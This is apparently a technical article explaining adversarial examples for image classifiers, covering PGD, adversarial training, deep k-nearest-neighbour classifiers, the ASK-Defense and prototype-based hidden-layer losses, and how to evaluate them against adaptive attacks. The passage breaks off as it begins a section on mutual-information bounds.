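# Nearest-neighbour training of hidden layers as a defence against adversarial examples, and how it fares under adaptive attack

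## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and nearest-neighbour classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually study these examples with image classifiers, where a neural network might label a photograph of a truck "automobile" after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have been proposing defences for more than a decade, and others have broken most of them.

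Some defences add a loss at a network's hidden layers that pulls each input towards training examples of its own class and away from examples of other classes. This approach borrows from the nearest-neighbour rule, a much older and simpler classifier. *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such defence, ASK-Defense, which trains on inputs already attacked through the same loss. Measuring whether these defences stop an attacker who knows about them is harder than it looks.

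### A classifier and its hidden layers

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including trucks, automobiles, ships and frogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input to a network that classifies them is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

The network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a non-linear function and passes on a new list. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write the network as a nested function, $f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)))$. The list that a middle layer produces for the truck photograph is the truck's hidden representation at that layer. It can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions (tens of thousands in the early layers of the networks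 Papernot and McDaniel used), so two photographs can be close together at one layer and far apart at another. Early layers typically respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer gives ten scores, called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make a loss small, usually the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. This loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward zero. No term in it directly constrains the hidden layers, so images of trucks and automobiles can be mixed together there in any way, as long as the last layer separates them.

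### PGD and adversarial training

Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image to find changes to the image that increase the loss.

The attacker has to stay within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any colour value. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 0.031. The budget is a crude proxy for changes a person would not see. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of limit highly restrictive as a picture of real threats. They still defend it because it makes claims precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under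 more realistic conditions too.

The standard attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For the truck photograph it runs like this:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 to each of the 3,072 values, so that the search starts somewhere inside the budget.
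2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each value, this gives the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient, and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 to the valid range.
5. Go back to the gradient computation and repeat for a set number of rounds.

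In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the return to the budget. Suppose a value of 120 starts at 123 and the step is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the last operation cuts back to 128. A cheaper relative, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops.

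PGD searches for an input that maximises a loss $L$ that the attacker chooses. Cross-entropy loss targets the network's ordinary output, while a loss built from distances between hidden representations would target those representations with the same search procedure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) treat the choice of loss as the key component of any attack tailored to a particular defence.

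Adversarial training turns the attack into training data. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given photograph under the current weights. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The trainer takes a batch of photographs, runs PGD on each one against the current weights, and then updates the weights on the perturbed photographs with their correct labels. Because each update changes the network, the attack has to be run afresh for the next batch. This is slow, since every attack step needs its own pass through the network.

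If training drove the inner maximum close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on those inputs. But PGD is not guaranteed to find that maximum, because the loss has many local maxima within the perturbation budget and gradient steps climb towards the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the local maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that gradient methods would seldom find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist.

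### Nearest neighbours, layer by layer

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier has no weights to train. It stores labelled examples, measures the distance from a new input to each, and outputs the most common label among the k closest. If k = 5 and the nearest neighbours are four trucks and one automobile, the classifier outputs "truck".

A nearest-neighbour classifier depends on how distance is measured. Distances between raw pixels work poorly, because shifting a truck slightly to the left changes many of the image's 3,072 numbers even though the truck is the same. Distances between hidden representations should work better, and Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) starts from this idea. DkNN takes a network already trained in the ordinary way and changes only how it makes predictions.

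The method first runs every training photograph through the network and stores its representation at each layer, along with its label. It then runs each new photograph through the network and, at each layer, finds the k stored representations closest to the new photograph's own. Papernot and McDaniel measure closeness by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and use k = 75. They use locality-sensitive hashing, an approximate search method, to keep the amount of computation manageable.

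The method then pools the labels from all the layers. For each candidate label $j$ it counts the neighbours that disagree:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer λ. They call this count the nonconformity of the label. Say the network has four layers, which makes 300 neighbours in all, and 290 of them are trucks. The nonconformity of "truck" is 10 and that of "automobile" is at least 290.

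A bare count of 10 is hard to interpret, since some datasets are messier than others. So the defender holds out a calibration set, labelled photographs that took no part in training (750 of them in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments with digits), and computes the nonconformity of each one's true label. The score for label $j$ on the new photograph is the share of calibration photographs whose nonconformity is at least as large:

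$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|},$$

with $A$ the set of calibration values. If 600 of the 750 have a nonconformity of 10 or more, "truck" scores 0.8. The prediction is the label with the highest score, and that highest score is the prediction's *credibility*. Papernot and McDaniel also define a *confidence*, which is one minus the second-highest score.

Confidence and credibility can differ. A doctored photograph might have 300 neighbours, of which 150 are trucks, 130 are automobiles and 20 are other things. "Truck" then has a nonconformity of 150. If 15 of the 750 calibration photographs have a nonconformity at least that high, "truck" scores 0.02. "Automobile", with a nonconformity of 170, might score 0.016. The method still outputs "truck", with a confidence of 0.984, because no other label has much support. But the credibility is only 0.02, which means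 the training data hardly support "truck" either. A system could refuse to act on such a prediction, or pass it to a person.

Later work often drops the calibration. Wang and colleagues define the DkNN's output as the class with the largest sum of neighbour scores over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal{L}$,

$$y_{\mathrm{DkNN}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} p_l^c(x),$$

where $p_l^c(x)$ is the score that the kNN vote at layer $l$ gives to class $c$. If those scores are simply shares of neighbours, this picks the same class as the original procedure on the same layers, ties aside, because a label with more neighbours always has a lower nonconformity. What goes missing is the credibility, and with it the option of flagging an input as suspicious.

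### Why neighbours might give an attack away

Softmax probabilities are little help in spotting adversarial examples, because networks often assign a higher probability to the wrong label on an adversarial image than to the right label on a clean one.

Papernot and McDaniel's argument for using neighbours is based on how a small perturbation grows as it passes through the network. The perturbed truck image is almost identical to the original in pixels, but its representation at the last layer is among the automobiles. Some layer in between must have moved it there, so checking the neighbours' labels at every layer should reveal the change, because the neighbours would be trucks in the early layers and automobiles in the later ones, and the pooled vote would be divided. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to place the image among automobiles at every layer, including the first ones,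 which respond to low-level features and have had little chance to amplify the perturbation. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to require changes so large that the picture would start to look like something else.

The argument depends on two conditions that ordinary training does not guarantee. First, most of a clean truck's nearest neighbours in the early layers must be trucks. Papernot and McDaniel say that the input is in the correct class "by definition" at the start, but this is true of its label and not necessarily of its nearest neighbours. Second, the automobiles must be too far away for a perturbation budget of 8 to move the truck among them. Cross-entropy training does not require this distance, so the automobiles may be close enough even when trucks surround the clean truck. Adding a loss at the hidden layers is an attempt to meet both conditions.

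### What the attacker knows

Anyone claiming that a defence works needs to state what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes three levels of knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

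An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still craft adversarial examples against it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) describe how to query the target for labels, train a substitute network on them, and compute adversarial examples on the substitute. These examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

The term "gray-box" has no fixed meaning. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complain that authors use the same words for different assumptions, and they prefer to list what the attacker can and cannot see. For a DkNN, such a list would include the network's weights, the layers that take part in the vote, k, the similarity measure and the stored examples. Wang and colleagues' gray-box attacker has nearly all of this and lacks only the choice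 of layers or the value of k, so it is far better informed than the word "gray" suggests. The usual advice is to assume a fully informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its whole design is public.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but a white-box attack need not be adaptive. For example, an attacker who has all of a DkNN's weights but runs PGD on the softmax output is making a non-adaptive white-box attack, because the DkNN does not use the softmax to classify inputs. Reusing an adaptive attack that beat another defence is not enough either. Tramèr and colleagues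 found this habit common, and they argue that the attack has to be designed for the specific defence.

### Gradient masking, and why a failed attack proves little

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a defence as masking its gradients when the slope of the loss at an image is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. Those examples still exist, but the attacker can't rely on the gradient to find them.

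Papernot, Jha and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier as their example when they described the problem in 2016. A minute change to one colour value of the truck almost always leaves its 75 neighbours at each layer the same, so the vote does not change and its gradient is exactly zero. When a larger change replaces one neighbour with another, the count jumps. PGD fails here because it needs a nonzero gradient to follow. An attacker can instead replace the hard vote with a smooth function of the distances, attack that function, and check whether the result also fools the real vote. Attacks on DkNN use versions of this method.

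Masking can also arise by accident in a smooth network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves its labels unchanged but pushes $p_y$ towards one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then shrinks towards zero, and limited numerical precision can round it to exactly zero. PGD stalls even though the rescaling has not made the network any harder to fool.

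Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should arouse suspicion:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Attacks with no budget at all still fail on some images, although with unlimited changes any classifier should fall.

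They warn that such tests may not catch every case.

All this matters for reading the number that most papers report. Robust accuracy under an attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has done what it can. What a defender wants to know is the share for which no adversarial example exists anywhere within the budget. For a test set of $n$ images these are

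$$R_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i], \qquad R_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack came up with for image $i$. The attack tries some members of $\mathcal{S}$ and the minimum runs over all of them, so $R_{\text{attack}}$ can never be lower than $R_{\text{true}}$. It is an upper bound. Checking every possibility is out of the question: with ε = 8 each colour value can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives one small photograph around $10^{3780}$ variants. Mathematical proof can sometimes supply a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues note that the available techniques mostly need networks designed with the proof in mind.

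Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that an image counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on 400 of 1,000 photographs, and another fools it on 350, including 100 that survived the first. The attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 65% separately but 50% together, and the true figure may be lower. The attacks also need to be of different kinds. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in its training, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

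The same problem affects comparisons between defences. If one model scores 50% and another 57% under the same attack, the second may be more robust, or the attack may be less suited to it. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

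## How the defence is trained

Training these defences, like attacking a DkNN, requires a smooth substitute for the nearest-neighbour vote. For an image of a truck, the loss falls as the image's hidden representation moves towards those of other trucks and rises as it moves towards those of automobiles. ASK-Defense takes such a loss from earlier work and mainly changes which images the loss compares.

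### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced the soft nearest neighbour loss in 2007. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain it as a matter of sampling. Take one image from a labelled batch, say a truck, and then pick one of the others at random, with close images much likelier than distant ones. The truck's loss is the negative log of the probability that the pick is another truck. For a batch of $b$ images with hidden representations $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, the average is

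$$l_{sn} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2/T}}.$$

The numerator sums an image's closeness to the other images of its class, and the denominator sums its closeness to every other image in the batch. When the loss is near zero, almost all of the closeness comes from the image's own class, so a kNN classifier using these representations would be accurate.

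The temperature $T$, which Frosst and colleagues added to the original loss, sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. At a low temperature only the nearest images matter, and at a very high one distance has little effect on the loss. Suppose the rest of the batch consists of another truck at squared distance 1, an automobile at 2 and a ship at 4. With $T = 1$, the other truck has 71% of the total closeness and the loss is 0.35. With $T = 0.1$, it has 99.995% and the loss is nearly zero. With $T = 100$, it has only 34% and the loss is 1.09, close to its value of log 3 if all three images were equally far away.

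Each time Frosst and colleagues compute the loss, they use gradient descent to look for the temperature $T$ that minimises it. This spares them from choosing a temperature and also prevents the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its representations. If $T$ were fixed, a network whose nearest neighbours were already mostly right could multiply every representation by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by a hundred, and so lower its loss without rearranging the representations.

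A low loss doesn't require all the trucks to gather at one point. Pick-ups and fire engines can sit in separate clusters, provided that no automobiles sit among them. Frosst and colleagues checked this on artificial points by giving each class two clusters and then minimising the loss, and both clusters survived. The loss also uses every image in the batch, unlike the older triplet loss, which compares an image with one example of its own class and one of another. (In most of their experiments with classifiers Frosst and colleagues maximised the loss at the hidden layers, which mixes the classes.)

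### The ASK loss

The ASK loss of Wang and colleagues keeps this ratio but puts different things into it. The image at the centre is an attacked image $x'$, every class supplies the same number $K$ of reference images, and the measure of closeness is usually cosine similarity. Write $f_l(x)$ for the representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The similarity between the attacked image and one reference image $r$ is

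$$A(x', r) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\big(f_l(x'), f_l(r)\big),$$

where τ is again a temperature. The next step combines the $K$ similarities for each class $c$ into a single number $S_c$. Wang and colleagues do this in two ways, one for attacking and one for defending:

$$S_c^{\text{attack}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(x', r_{c,k})\Big), \qquad S_c^{\text{defence}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(A(x', r_{c,k})\big).$$

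For an image whose correct label is $y$, the ASK loss at layer $l$ is then

$$L^l_{\text{ask}} = -\log \frac{S_y}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} S_c},$$

averaged over the choice of reference images. $C$ is the number of classes. This is ordinary cross-entropy with $\log S_c$ in the place of the logits: closeness to the trucks now does the work that the network's last layer does in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also connect the loss to mutual information, a measure of how much the attacked image reveals about the references of its own class.

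The two versions of $S_c$ agree when each class has one reference image, but can differ greatly when classes have more. Suppose an attacked image of a truck has cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 with five reference images of trucks, and 0.6 with each of five reference images of automobiles, and let τ = 0.1. The defence uses the sum of exponentials, which is about 16,300 for the trucks, almost all of it from the two closest, and 2,000 for the automobiles. The attack uses the exponential of the mean, which is about 220 for the trucks and 400 for the automobiles. The defence's version therefore scores the image as a truck by a wide margin, while the attack's version scores it as closer to the automobiles.

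Each choice has a plausible reason. The defender's sum lets a class keep several clusters, as the soft nearest neighbour loss does. The attacker has to change a majority of the neighbours, and moving the image right next to a single automobile would win only one vote out of five. The attacker's mean spreads the effort evenly over the $K$ references of each class.

### A worked example, and a wrong sign

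Take three classes with one reference image each, and τ = 0.1. A clean photograph of a truck has a cosine of 0.9 with the reference truck, 0.6 with the automobile and 0.5 with the ship. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + e^{6} + e^{5}} = -\log 0.936 \approx 0.07.$$

An attacker now perturbs the photograph, and the cosines become 0.7, 0.75 and 0.5. The automobile is narrowly the nearest neighbour, and the loss is

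$$-\log\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7} + e^{7.5}+ e^{5}} = -\log 0.359 \approx 1.02.$$

The temperature decides how much of this change the loss registers:

| Temperature τ | Loss on the clean truck | Loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00005 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.05 |

The attack hardly shows at τ = 1 and shows very clearly at τ = 0.03, but at τ = 0.03 an image that is already well placed contributes almost nothing to training. Wang and colleagues train with τ = 0.1 and attack their baseline models with τ = 0.03, which they chose by trying several values on a small batch.

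Wang and colleagues print the cosine similarity in the loss with a minus sign, as $-\frac{1}{\tau}\cos(\cdot)$, which will cause a problem for anyone implementing it. The sign is still there in the journal version, published in September 2022, but it can't be what they meant. With the minus sign, the clean truck in the example would have a loss of 4.33 and the attacked one a loss of 2.20, so an attacker who maximised the loss would push trucks back towards trucks, and training would pull them towards automobiles. But Wang and colleagues say that minimising the loss brings the attacked image closer to its own class.

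The minus sign does belong in the other measure they use, $-\frac{1}{\tau}\|f_l(x') - f_l(r)\|$, since a small distance means a high similarity. The plus sign for the cosine also follows from the soft nearest neighbour loss. If two representations $u$ and $v$ have length one, then $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, and so

$$e^{-\|u-v\|^2/T} = e^{-2/T}\, e^{2\cos(u,v)/T}.$$

The factor $e^{-2/T}$ is the same for every pair and cancels from the ratio, leaving a cosine with a plus sign, at temperature τ = T/2. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, a network can't lower this loss by scaling up its representations.

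### How strongly each reference image pulls

The derivative of the loss shows where training applies its effort. Let $q_k$ be the share of reference image $k$ in the total similarity, and let $Q$ be the combined share of the image's own class, so that the loss is $-\log Q$. With the defence's version of $S_c$,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ask}}}{\partial A_k} = \begin{cases} -\,q_k\,\dfrac{1-Q}{Q} & \text{if } k \text{ belongs to the image's own class,}\\[2mm] q_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

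The total pull towards the image's own class is $1 - Q$, and the total push away from the other classes is the same. Each is 0.06 for the clean truck and 0.64 for the attacked truck, about ten times as much. Nearly all of the push on the attacked truck is away from the automobile (0.59), and the rest is away from the ship (0.05).

The loss therefore concentrates on images that an attack has displaced, and on whichever class they are nearest to. It shrinks once an image is surrounded by others of its own class. The optimiser changes weights that produce the representations of both the image and the reference images, so the reference representations move too.

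### Several layers at once

Against a DkNN that votes at several layers, the ASK-Attack maximises a weighted sum,

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \omega_l L^l_{\text{ask}}(x + \delta), \qquad \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \omega_l = 1,$$

using the same steps as PGD. Wang and colleagues tune the weights $\omega_l$ on a small batch as well. For the third and fourth convolutional blocks of a network trained on CIFAR-10 they settled on 0.5 each. For a network trained on Imagenette, a set of ten classes taken from the larger ImageNet collection, they settled on 0.1 and 0.9.

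The training objective of Frosst and colleagues already sums the soft nearest neighbour loss over the hidden layers, although the journal paper contrasts their loss with this sum and describes it as working on a single layer. The more important differences are that the ASK loss is centred on the attacked image and that Wang and colleagues choose its references differently.

### Choosing the reference images

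The loss depends heavily on its reference set. For the attack, Wang and colleagues search the stored training images for the $K$ nearest neighbours of the clean image within each class. With $K = 5$ and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an image of a truck gets the five nearest trucks, the five nearest automobiles and so on, for a total of 50 reference images per layer. They search once, before the first gradient step, and keep the references fixed during the attack.

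The search has to be run separately within each class, because an ordinary search for the five nearest neighbours of a clean truck image might well return five trucks. The truck class's share would then be exactly one however the attacker changed the image, and the gradient would be zero. Searching every class ensures that the reference set always contains examples from other classes for the attacker to move the image towards.

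Exact searches take too much computation to use during training. Each weight update shifts the representation of every training image, so an image's nearest neighbours may change. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data in batches of 128 takes 391 updates. Recomputing every representation at each update would raise the number of forward passes from 50,000 to nearly 20 million. Wang and colleagues instead draw a *reference batch* at random, again with a fixed number of images from each class. They call this method non-local sampling with class constraints.

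On CIFAR-10, the class constraints are hardly needed to give each image a companion from its own class, since a random batch of 128 almost always contains several images of any given class. With a hundred equally common classes, though, about 28% of the images in such a batch would have no companion. The numerator of the loss would be zero for those images and its logarithm undefined. Equal numbers also make the comparison between classes fair. If a batch contained twenty automobiles and eight trucks, the automobiles would have a larger total similarity just because there were more of them.

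Using random references instead of exact nearest neighbours changes which representations have a low loss. With exact neighbours, a pick-up needs only a few other pick-ups nearby. If the truck class forms two clusters of equal size, pick-ups and fire engines, then five randomly drawn trucks have a 1 in 32 chance of all being fire engines. With a single reference truck, the chance is 1 in 2. In those cases the loss pulls the pick-up towards the fire engines, so training favours one cluster per class more strongly when there are fewer references per class.

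The attack used in training also differs from the ASK-Attack, which Wang and colleagues later use for testing. The training attack uses random references instead of exact neighbours, takes the sum instead of the mean, and has a higher temperature. Wang and colleagues found that random references weaken the ASK-Attack, so the network probably trains against a weaker attack than the one used in testing.

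### ASK-Defense step by step

Wang and colleagues train the network's ordinary output and its hidden layer together. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, L_{\text{ce}}(\theta, x^{\text{adv1}}, y) + \lambda \sum_{l} L^l_{\text{ask}}(\theta_l, x^{\text{adv2}}, X^l) \Big],$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is cross-entropy, $\theta_l$ stands for the weights up to layer $l$ and $X^l$ is the reference set. Each clean image $x$ gives rise to two adversarial examples, one per loss. For every batch, training goes as follows:

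1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a reference batch with $K$ images from each class.
2. Attack each image in the batch so as to raise the cross-entropy. The result is $x^{\text{adv1}}$, exactly as in ordinary adversarial training.
3. Go back to the clean image and attack it again, this time so as to raise the ASK loss at the chosen layer. The result is $x^{\text{adv2}}$.
4. Perturb the reference images as well.
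5. Compute the cross-entropy on $x^{\text{adv1}}$ and the ASK loss on $x^{\text{adv2}}$, add them with weight λ, and take one gradient step on the weights.

In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, the weight update uses a perturbed reference batch. This is easy to miss because the ASK loss in their printed objective compares the attacked image with $X^l$, a set of unmodified training images. Their definition of the second attack includes perturbed copies of the references alongside the originals. A network trained by the pseudocode learns to keep attacked trucks near other attacked trucks, while a DkNN in use compares an attacked truck with clean ones. These aims overlap a good deal but are not identical, and someone reproducing the method would have to choose between them.

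Making two separate attacks has a mathematical advantage over making one attack on the combined loss. For any two functions of δ,

$$\max_{\delta} L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \max_{\delta} L_{\text{ask}} \;\geq\; \max_{\delta}\,\big(L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda L_{\text{ask}}\big),$$

because a single perturbation can't do better on either part than the perturbation chosen for that part alone. A trainer who drives down the left side therefore drives down a ceiling on the damage from any one image that targets the output and the hidden layer together. This holds for the true maxima. PGD may miss them, and then the quantity that training reduces is no longer a ceiling.

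With λ = 0 the method becomes plain adversarial training, and with a very large λ it trains almost entirely against the attack on the hidden layer. Wang and colleagues set λ = 1. Both losses are negative logs of a share, so at this setting the attacked truck in the example, which has 36% of the similarity on its own class, adds as much to the total loss as an image whose correct label gets a probability of 36%. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the cross-entropy part with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, while keeping the ASK part unchanged.

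They apply the ASK loss only at the fourth of five convolutional blocks. This is the tenth layer in VGG16, which they train on CIFAR-10, and the thirteenth in ResNet18, which they train on Imagenette. They chose this block based on trial runs. The first two blocks had not learned features good enough for nearest-neighbour classification, and the fifth is so close to the output that it behaves much like it. A loss at the third block did not protect the fourth, but a loss at the fourth protected both about as well as separate losses at each. This may be because the gradient of a loss at the fourth block reaches the weights of all the blocks before it, while the gradient of a loss at the third does not reach the fourth block's weights.

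Wang and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as comparable to that of conventional adversarial training, but counting passes through the network puts it at roughly double. If each attack takes ten steps, conventional adversarial training needs about eleven forward and backward passes per batch, ten for the attack and one for the update. ASK-Defense needs about eleven more, although these stop at the fourth block, and it also has to process and perturb the reference batch. This is still far less computation than searching for exact neighbours at every update.

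### Learned centres instead of examples

A defence can pull images towards their class without drawing any reference images. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give each class a *prototype*, a single point in the space of hidden representations. They build on an earlier method that gathers each class around a centre in the network's second-to-last layer, and add terms that drive the classes apart. Their prototype conformity loss is

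$$L_{\text{PC}} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|h_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq y_i}\big(\|h_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|\big)\Big\},$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $w_j$ is the centre of class $j$. The opening term is the distance from a truck to the truck centre, which training shortens. Inside the sum, training lengthens the distance from the truck to every other centre, and also the distance between the truck centre and every other centre. The centres are weights like any others. They start somewhere and move by gradient descent, so they need not coincide with the average of their class.

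A small example in two dimensions shows how the loss behaves. Put the truck centre at (0, 0), the automobile centre at (4, 0) and the ship centre at (0, 3). A clean truck at (1, 0) has a loss of

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3 + 4) + (3.16 + 3)\big] = -5.58.$$

If an attack moves the truck image to (3, 0), right beside the automobile centre, the loss rises to −3.12, as a defender would hope. Doubling every coordinate, including those of the centres, lowers the clean truck's loss to −11.16 and the attacked truck's to −6.24, which is below the clean truck's loss before the doubling. The attacked truck is still next to the automobile centre, so the doubling has not improved robustness. Nothing in the formula limits this kind of decrease, so a falling loss is weak evidence that the classes have become harder to confuse. Robustness depends on the distance between classes relative to how far a perturbation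 can move an image.

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues use the 110-layer network ResNet-110 and apply the loss at three points late in the network. Middle layers produce large arrays, with one grid of values for each feature. An auxiliary branch averages each grid into one number and, at the earliest of the three points, passes the averages through an extra layer with 512 outputs. The loss acts on the branch's output. Good separation there does not guarantee good separation in the full arrays, because averaging discards where in the picture a feature occurred. The three sets of ten centres add only about 18,000 numbers to the network, not counting the branches.

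Mustafa and colleagues first train on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then with both losses for another 300. According to the notes accompanying their code, starting with cross-entropy alone makes the clusters form sooner. The trained network classifies images by its softmax output, as usual, though assigning each image to the nearest centre worked equally well in their experiments.

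Adversarial training is optional in this design. It uses the fast gradient sign method or PGD to make adversarial examples against the combined loss, and adds them to the clean images. Mustafa and colleagues vary the perturbation budget at random between about 2.6 and 12.8 on the 0–255 scale. Because a single attack targets the sum of the losses, this method lacks the upper bound that comes from attacking each loss separately.

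### What the two designs pull, and towards what

| | ASK-Defense | Prototype conformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| What training pulls | Attacked images | Clean images, plus attacked ones if the trainer adds them |
| Towards what | Random training images of the same class, new for every batch | One learned centre per class |
| Away from what | Mostly the closest images of other classes | The centres of all other classes, with equal force |
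| Where | The fourth convolutional block | Three points in the later layers, two of them through a branch |
| Extra cost | A further attack and a reference batch at every update | Centres and branches, and a second stage of training |

The forces in the third row are equal because the loss uses plain distances, and the gradient of $\|h_i - w_j\|$ with respect to $h_i$ always has length one. A nearby automobile centre therefore pushes an attacked truck no harder than a distant frog centre does, and the pull towards the truck centre doesn't weaken as the truck approaches. The ASK loss differs on both counts because its forces depend on each reference image's share of the total. It concentrates them on the images and classes most at risk, which seems better for a defence.

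Comparing images with class centres takes little compute, and the centres change slowly, whereas a reference batch containing a few random trucks gives a different target at every update. But each class has only one centre, so pick-ups and fire engines have to converge on the same point, even where keeping them apart would not have reduced accuracy. This suits a classifier that assigns images to the nearest centre. A kNN vote, however, only needs the few nearest neighbours to belong to the right class, and the ASK loss, at least in the version used for training, requires little more than that.

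The first row shows the most important difference for robustness. Without adversarial training, the prototype loss is computed only on clean images. It separates them into groups, which is meant to make a perturbation of 8 too small to move a truck from one group to another, but the training doesn't check whether this works. The second attack in ASK-Defense searches for perturbations that move a truck into another group, and the weight update works against those it finds.

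Later designs mix the two. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) trains the feature layers on clean and attacked images together, pulling them towards the prototype of their own class and away from the others. It updates the prototypes from clean images only, so an attack during training can displace an image without directly shifting the prototype it is pulled towards. The pseudocode for ASK-Defense perturbs the references along with the images, so its references lack this stability.

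## What theory says class clustering can guarantee

A hidden layer that groups images of trucks together looks safer than one that mixes them with images of automobiles, but showing that attacks will fail takes a further argument. Wang and colleagues argue from mutual information, and Mustafa and colleagues argue from the gap between classes. Neither argument establishes robustness as it stands, but weaker versions of both hold, and they show which quantities a defender would have to measure.

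### The mutual-information bound

The mutual information between two quantities $X$ and $Z$ is the average of $\ln \frac{p(X|Z)}{p(X)}$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Learning which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to gives ln 10, or 2.30, nats of information.

Wang and colleagues relate the ASK loss to the mutual information between an attacked image $x'$ and the reference data $X^+$ from its own class:

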